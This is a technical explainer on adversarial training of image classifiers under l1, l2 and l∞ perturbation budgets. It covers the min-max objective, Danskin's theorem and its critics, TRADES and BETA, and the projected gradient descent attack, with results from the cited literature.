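# Adversarial Training with Projected Gradient Descent under l1 and l2 Perturbation Budgets

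## Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Adversarial training is a way to train machine-learning models so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the change that most increases the current model's error, and the model then learns from the altered input. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the input in small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers set that limit with a norm, which measures the size of a change. Most published work uses the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. The l1 and l2 norms instead combine the changes across the whole input, and they lead to different attacks and different trained models.

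### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An image is represented as a list of numbers called pixel values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 (no light) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network turns these numbers into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, which determine how the scores depend on the pixel values.

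Training needs a measure of error, called the loss and written L(θ, x, y) for an image x with correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives it only 1%.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes it efficiently, as it does the weight gradient in training. The attacker can then increase the loss by slightly raising the pixel values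 with positive entries and lowering those with negative ones.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. The change added to the original input x is called the perturbation, δ, so the altered input is x + δ.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his co-authors then changed every input value by 0.007 in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, prints both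 pictures with these confidence figures. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled web photographs. The subset in general use has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

The perturbation in the panda example is unusually small. The attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would therefore have erased the change. This makes the example good evidence about the function the network computes, but not about attacks on stored images. The budgets now in common use allow changes that survive in an 8-bit file.

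The phenomenon already had its name by then. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had set out to find, for a given image x and a chosen wrong label l, the smallest change r that would make a classifier f return that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image with m pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, and they searched for a suitable weighting. The method produced adversarial examples visually close to the originals for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, they showed randomly chosen pictures that the network had recognised correctly. After alteration,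 it labelled them all "ostrich".

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations of similar size. Szegedy and his co-authors showed this on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values per image and 60,000 training examples. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations made against that network, with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel value, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters far more than its length, which is why training on randomly distorted images leaves a network vulnerable to many adversarial perturbations.

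Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made against one network can fool another. Examples made against a network with layers of 200 units caused error rates of 20.3% on the 100-unit network and 38.2% on a simple linear classifier. The rates varied widely between pairs of models, with some as low as 2%, but they were high enough to rule out the idea that each network has only its own accidental flaws.

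The UMBC course slides *adversarial robustness* credit Biggio and co-authors with parallel work in the same year and list earlier studies of attacks on classifiers going back to 2004.

Goodfellow et al. argued that linear behavior is enough to explain why such small changes have such large effects, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their argument starts from a model that computes only a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum rises by εmn. The combined effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. For an image with 3,072 pixel values and a change of 8/255 to each, the sum rises by about 96m. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and with weights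 of equal size the sum would typically shift by less than 2m.

The experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" support the argument that linearity makes models vulnerable, more firmly for linear models than for deep ones. A logistic regression model, which is linear apart from its final step, had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose to 99% when every pixel value was moved by up to 0.25 in the worst direction, so adversarial examples do not require nonlinearity. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation in one step by treating the network as linear, caused one MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of test images. The network was therefore close enough to linear for this approximation to work on most images, but the result does not show whether linearity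 accounts for all of the network's adversarial examples.

### Norms and budgets

Any classifier will fail if an attacker may replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore means little until someone states which changes count. The usual way to state it is to choose a norm and a maximum size. For a perturbation δ with d entries, the three norms are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

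The l1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For an image with three pixel values, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an l1 norm of 0.7, an l2 norm of 0.5 and an l∞ norm of 0.4.

The perturbation budget is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a chosen radius ε:

$$\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\},\qquad p\in\{1,2,\infty\}$$

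Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, include this condition in the definition of the budget, and it matters a good deal for l1. The attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the set of allowed perturbations as a formal statement of the attacker's power, and their version of adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation in that set.

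Under an l∞ budget, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, regardless of changes to the others, so a typical attack makes a small change everywhere. An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Changing one value by 0.4 uses as much of this budget as changing four values by 0.1 each, so an attacker can make large changes to a few values if most of the image stays the same. An l2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so changing one value by 0.4 uses as much of the budget as changing sixteen values by 0.1 each. Because large single changes use up the l2 budget quickly, attackers do better to spread the perturbation over many pixels, with larger changes where the classifier is most sensitive.

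An l1 budget permits sparse changes but does not require them. Attacks under l1 budgets tend to concentrate on few pixel values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the attacks depend on this concentration by capping the change to any one value while keeping the l1 budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The attacks found other, more spread-out perturbations within the same budget. Results were more mixed for adversarially trained models. Requiring most pixel values to stay unchanged is a different constraint, based on the l0 "norm", which counts the changed values regardless of how much each one changes.

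The three norms are exact and easy to compute with, but they don't measure how noticeable a change is to a person. For example, shifting a picture one pixel to the left can produce a large perturbation under all three, yet a person would not notice it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, describes robustness to perturbations that are small under such norms as necessary but not sufficient.

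### The usual radii

Most of the results use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 3,072 pixel values. When these values are scaled to [0, 1], the usual radii are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞ (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*).

An l1 radius of 12 lets an attacker change twelve pixel values from 0 to 1, or change many more by smaller amounts. An l2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range if all the others stay fixed. The l∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value at once by up to eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Because the three radii measure different quantities, comparing the numbers alone does not show which budget is the most permissive.

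The radii are conventions. According to Croce and colleagues, they should be small enough that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label. How small that is depends on the dataset. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, and people can still read the digits after an l∞ change of 0.25, about eight times the CIFAR-10 radius. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an l∞ radius of 4/255.

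Papers use different perturbation budgets even on CIFAR-10. Zhong and colleagues list 24 as the common l1 radius. *S2O* (2026), which tests models against all three norms, uses an l1 radius of 12 with either 0.5 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞, or 1.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and radius, and two figures for "l1 robustness" may refer to different budgets.

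### Accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The 1,000 images it originally misclassified count as errors in both figures.

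True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Computing it is NP-hard even for very small networks and impractical for large ones. Researchers instead estimate it by running attacks, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overestimates it.

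The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must query the model or transfer adversarial examples from another one. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained under an l∞ budget was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% accurate against black-box transfer attacks. The white-box setting is the harder test because a white-box attacker can also use any black-box method, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes it as the focus of rigorous evaluation. White-box evaluation also doesn't rely on the weights staying secret.

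### How much work each norm has received

The l∞ budget is the most studied, followed by l2 and then l1. The early history partly explains this order. Szegedy et al. measured their perturbations in l2, but Goodfellow et al. argued for l∞. They reasoned that 8-bit images discard differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore a change that stays below that size in every pixel value. Their fast attack also used l∞, and Mądry et al. then concentrated on the same norm.

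When RobustBench had gathered more than 120 evaluations, its CIFAR-10 leaderboards held 63 models for l∞ and 18 for l2. It had no l1 leaderboard, but its makers listed l1 among possible additions. Croce and Hein argued in 2021 that l1 deserved more attention because its sparse changes leave most of an image unchanged and so should not alter a classifier's decision. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues still reported that most work focused on l∞ and l2.

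## The min-max objective and the weight update

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause on each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a min-max problem. For a budget with norm p and radius ε, it reads

$$\min_\theta\ \rho(\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

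As before, θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the distribution of images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation searches for the worst δ, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image, knowing the weights. Nobody can compute an average over all possible images, so training uses the average over the training set.

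Mądry and his co-authors trace this type of problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Wald took the maximum over possible states of the world, whereas adversarial training takes it over the perturbations in the budget. Robust optimisation, the field that studies such worst-case problems, has used the same form for decades.

A small value of ρ would guarantee robustness against every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss within the budget is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can cause an error on that image. The share of images on which some allowed perturbation causes an error is therefore at most ρ/0.69. A ρ of 0.07 would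 limit that share to about 10%. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss for each image and the true distribution of images. Training uses a finite set of images and perturbations that may not be the worst ones, so a low training loss does not prove robustness.

### The training loop

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, sets out the procedure roughly as follows:

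1. Take a batch of labelled training images, often 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search the budget, usually with PGD, for the perturbation that most raises the loss on each image.
3. Add each perturbation to its image and keep the original label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
5. Average the gradients over the batch and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
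6. Take the next batch and search again, this time against the updated weights.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an l∞ radius of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each, starting from a random point in the budget. They ran one search per image on each pass through the data. They saw no benefit in repeating the search from several starting points, because the image would get a new one on the next pass. Each attack step requires a gradient computation, so seven steps plus the weight update take eight computations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

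### The linear case

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the inner maximum exactly. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Its margin on an image is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The two-class cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. Leaving aside the condition that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the largest possible reduction is

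$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,-y(w\cdot\delta)=\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}w\cdot\delta$$

The quantity ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. Substituting it into the loss removes the inner maximum, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, show:

$$\min_w\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\right)$$

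Each budget has a different dual norm. For an image with label +1 and the weights (4, −2, 2, 1), the worst perturbations are:

| Budget | Worst perturbation | Fall in margin | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | ε × (−1, 1, −1, −1) | 9ε | l1: sum of absolute weights |
| l2 | ε × (−0.8, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2) | 5ε | l2: Euclidean length |
| l1 | ε × (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 4ε | l∞: largest absolute weight |

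The l∞ attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε. The l1 attacker uses the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight, where each unit of change lowers the margin most. The best l2 perturbation points in the opposite direction to the weight vector.

The dual norm also determines which classifiers training favours. An l2 attacker can lower the margin by 2ε whether the weights are (2, 0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1, 1). An l∞ attacker can lower it by 2ε for the sparse weights and 4ε for the even ones, so an l∞ budget favours classifiers that rely on few pixel values. An l1 attacker can lower it by 2ε for the sparse weights but only ε for the even ones, so an l1 budget penalises heavy reliance on any single pixel value.

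Ribeiro and his co-authors compare the l2 version to ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, and the l∞ version to Lasso, which penalises their absolute sum and sets many of them to zero. They tested the similarity to Lasso by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. Adversarial training with a preset l∞ radius explained about 35% of the variance, and Lasso with a tuned penalty explained about 38%. Unlike the ridge and Lasso penalties, the adversarial penalty is inside the loss, so once an image's margin is far above ε‖w‖\*, its loss is close to zero and shrinking the weights further barely reduces it.

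The same reasoning applies approximately to neural networks. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, define the margin m as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and replace the network with its linear approximation around x. A prediction is then robust when

$$m(x,y)>\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

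where p is the norm of the budget and q its dual. An l1 budget therefore limits the largest entry of the input gradient, and an l∞ budget limits the sum of the absolute entries. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, because the gradient changes within the budget.

### Danskin's theorem and its critics

Step 4 of the loop treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and shifts when they change. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss on one image within the budget. The theorem requires a closed and bounded budget and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously. The rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is then

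$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

where 𝒮\*(θ) contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of φ is simply the ordinary weight gradient at that perturbation. The shift in the worst perturbation drops out because, at a maximum, a slight movement of δ within the budget cannot raise the loss to first order.

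Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that a small enough step against the weight gradient at *any* worst perturbation lowers φ, provided that gradient is not zero. They acknowledged two gaps between the theorem and real networks.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss, but most networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so the loss has corners where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues replied that these points have measure zero and that training should never land exactly on one. The theorem also requires the highest point in the budget, while PGD finds local maxima, which need not be the highest. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This supports the claim that an update lowers the loss near the perturbation PGD found, but not that it lowers the loss at the worst perturbation in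 the full budget.

Later work only partly closes these gaps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with corners, but that version needs an exact maximiser, and a poor approximation can produce a zero gradient that stalls training. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version with approximate maximisers, but only for smooth functions.

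Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary itself is false, even with a smooth loss and an exact maximiser. Cevher, a co-author, gives a counterexample with a single weight θ and the loss θδ, where δ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The highest loss, φ(θ), is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but any step in the opposite direction, however small, takes θ below zero and raises |θ|. The proof of the corollary shows that φ rises along the gradient, but its inference that φ falls in the opposite direction fails at a corner, where φ can rise both ways.

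In that example, no direction would help because θ is already at its best value, but the problem can also arise when a better direction exists. Suppose two perturbations of an image cause the same highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of size η against (1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5η but raises it at the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses by η.

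Latorre and colleagues built a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) on this idea. It finds several adversarial examples for each update and computes the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training, and training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain this result.

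Near ties are probably common, even if exact ties are rare. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points, they found widely separated perturbations with similar losses, so a weight update of ordinary size could easily lower the loss at one and raise it at another. They still saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cevher himself concedes in his lecture that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice. The criticism invalidated a proof that many papers relied on, but the training loop has not changed.

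### Convergence and the choice of optimiser

Training can fail to converge even with exact inner maxima. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a simple linear classifier, training may never reach a robust equilibrium, though one exists, if the attacker and classifier alternate best responses to each other. The usual loop takes small weight steps instead of complete best responses, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

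Feng and Paudice (2026) analysed gradient steps on the linear l∞ problem in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They assumed that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation. With any constant step size, the weights then turn towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. Earlier proofs had required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the number of inputs. This convergence is slow. After t steps the remaining error is proportional to ln ln t / ln t, a ratio that is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

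They also proved that no single rate of convergence covers all datasets. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed positive value, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss goes up again infinitely often. This happens because the l1 dual norm has a corner wherever a weight equals zero. Small weights jump back and forth across that corner, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the useful weight. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion tiny input values, so it is an extreme case that one should not expect in ordinary data.

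Other versions of the linear problem are easier. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows that l2 adversarial training with a squared-error loss has a single minimum, and that from any other point some learning rate brings the weights closer to it. For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the corner by replacing the dual norm with a separate, constrained variable. The error of their gradient method falls as 1/k after k steps, or 1/k² with acceleration, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on FGSM examples.

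For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rose and then hovered around 2 divided by the step size. In adversarial training, under both l∞ and l2 attacks, it rose and then drifted down. Small random perturbations did not have this effect, which suggests the attack itself caused the decline. The experiments used the full dataset for every update and a squared-error loss, so the results may not apply to the usual training with small batches and cross-entropy.

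The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained the same 11-million-parameter network with three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, and Muon, which equalises the strength of a matrix update across directions. With l∞ training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 45.8% for SGD, 43.9% for Muon and 39.6% for AdamW. With l1 training, accuracy under l1 attacks was 53.1% for SGD and 49.6% for AdamW. AdamW's clean accuracy was also about 13 percentage points below SGD's in both cases, so its lower robust accuracy may reflect poor training in general. They list a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, which is far too high for AdamW if they used it there too.

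### TRADES

The min-max objective does not distinguish between an image that the network already gets wrong and one that it gets wrong only after an attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by writing robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

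Minimizing natural error can conflict with minimizing robust error. For example, suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into pieces of length ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the labels makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point is close enough to a boundary for an attacker to change the answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

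Their method, TRADES, replaces the two kinds of error with losses that gradient methods can minimise:

$$\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta))\right]$$

Here f gives the network's output probabilities and ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the original and the perturbed image. This second term doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The attack has to start from slight random noise, because the difference between the outputs is smallest at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero.

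In the original l∞ test on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES had lower clean accuracy, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%.

### The non-zero-sum formulation

TRADES changes what the attack compares but still has it maximise a smooth loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is the wrong goal for an attacker who wants to cause errors. Lowering cross-entropy makes sense for the weight update, since a low loss rules out an error, but an attack can reach a high loss without causing one.

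Cevher's lecture illustrates the point with four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation gives the probabilities (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), so the model misclassifies the input with a loss of 0.71. Another gives (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), so the model is still correct, but the loss is 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second perturbation and misses the adversarial example. This problem can arise only with three or more classes, because with two classes a loss above ln 2 always means an error.

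Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a separate objective. In their formulation, f gives the network's class scores before softmax:

$$\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\quad\text{where}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \left[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right]$$

The attacker maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The game is non-zero-sum because the attacker maximises a different quantity from the one the weight update minimises. The BETA attack searches once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. A negative result rules out errors only if the search has found the true maximum, which a gradient search on a deep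 network may miss.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, change the attacker's objective in a similar way. Their attacker maximises a lower bound on the classification error, which they obtain by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. With this change they prove that the PGD search converges, and they bound the number of training steps for two-layer networks of any width on linearly separable data.

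Robey and colleagues compared the training methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, an l∞ radius of 8/255 and ten attack steps during training. They tested each network at its best point in training and again at the end, using 40-step PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All figures are percentages:

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, end | APGD, best | APGD, end |
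|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 47.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| BETA | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

At their best points in training, PGD and BETA were almost equally robust. TRADES's large lead in the 2019 test had shrunk to two points under the PGD attack and disappeared under APGD. BETA's main advantage was that it stayed robust to the end of training, whereas the other methods lost some robustness to robust overfitting. Stopping PGD training early gives about the same robustness with less computation, since BETA needs nine searches per image on a ten-class dataset.

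## Projected gradient descent as the inner attack

A formula gives the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but not for a neural network, so adversarial training searches for it at each update, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD).

### The algorithm

For an image x with label y, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the perturbed image x + δ.
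3. Add to δ the step of size α that this gradient predicts will raise the loss most.
4. If δ is now outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Move any pixel value of x + δ that is below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.
6. Repeat from step 2 until K steps are complete.

Some versions start from the unaltered image instead of a random point.

The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attack increases the loss L. The name comes from optimisation, where the standard task is to minimise a function. Increasing L is the same as decreasing −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

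The best step depends on how one measures its size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the general rule, with Π for the projection:

$$v_p(\delta)=\arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le\alpha}\ v\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_t+v_p(\delta_t)\big)$$

The first formula gives the step with the largest predicted rise in the loss among all steps of norm at most α. This is the same problem as the attack on a linear classifier, with the step size α in place of the radius ε. Attackers usually measure the step with the same norm as the budget. The steepest-ascent step has length α however small the gradient is. Attackers use it instead of adding the raw gradient because, as Maini and colleagues note, gradients at the original images are typically too small for efficient progress. The cross-entropy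 loss is nearly flat when a network assigns the correct label a probability close to 1.

Under an l∞ budget, the best step is α times the sign of each gradient entry. For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), this step is α × (1, −1, 1, 1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 9α. As in the linear case, an l2 step keeps the proportions of the gradient, and an l1 step changes only the first value.

The l∞ projection limits each entry of δ separately to the range from −ε to ε. Suppose the radius is 8/255, the step size is 2/255, and the current perturbation is (7, −3, −8, 0)/255. The step above changes it to (9, −5, −6, 2)/255. The first entry exceeds the radius, so the projection gives (8, −5, −6, 2)/255. If the fourth pixel value was originally 254/255, adding 2/255 would take it past full brightness, so the attack reduces that entry to 1/255. The two corrections are independent under l∞ but not under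 l1.

### Step size, step count and restarts

The step size and the number of steps determine how far the search can move. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of 2/255, which add up to 14/255. The l∞ budget gives each pixel value a range 16/255 wide, so the search could reach either end of the range from most starting values.

Steps that are too small can make PGD weaker than a single large step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, against classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data, PGD with ten steps of 0.01 caused less damage than FGSM, and overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, so if the radius is 0.3, PGD stops well short of the edge, which FGSM reaches in one step.

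Large fixed steps can also trap the search in a cycle. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two pixel values, for which the l∞ budget is a square. Suppose the loss peaks just above the square's top edge. Every step pushes the perturbation up and out of the square, and the projection returns it to the edge. One step also carries it sideways past the peak, and the next carries it back by the same amount, so the search alternates between two points forever. Each step depends only on the current point, so once the search returns exactly to an earlier point, further steps are useless. Stopping the attack at that moment gives the same measured robustness with up to 96% less computation.

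A step size of a quarter of the radius is a common compromise. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used it, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it with 20 training steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared three fixed step sizes, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A quarter of the radius with momentum most often found the most adversarial examples. They also found that the loss levels off after a few steps at nearly any fixed step size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

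A restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the best result. Restarts help when some starting points lead to lower local maxima of the loss than others. Since 20 restarts take 20 times as much computation, researchers use them mainly for testing.

### The cost of K steps

Each attack step adds a gradient computation to the one for the weight update. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) and many other papers therefore estimate that training with K steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. The trained network is no slower to use than one trained the ordinary way.

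The rule slightly overstates the computation required. A gradient computation consists of a forward pass, which gives the loss, and a backward pass, which gives the gradient. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes because it also computes the weight gradients. An attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so its backward pass takes about as much as one forward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore counts the equivalent of 27 forward passes for an update with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss. An ordinary update takes three, so the ratio is nine, even though TRADES also has to process the unaltered image. By the same count, an update with seven attack steps and the usual loss takes 17 forward passes, or 5.7 times as many as an ordinary update.

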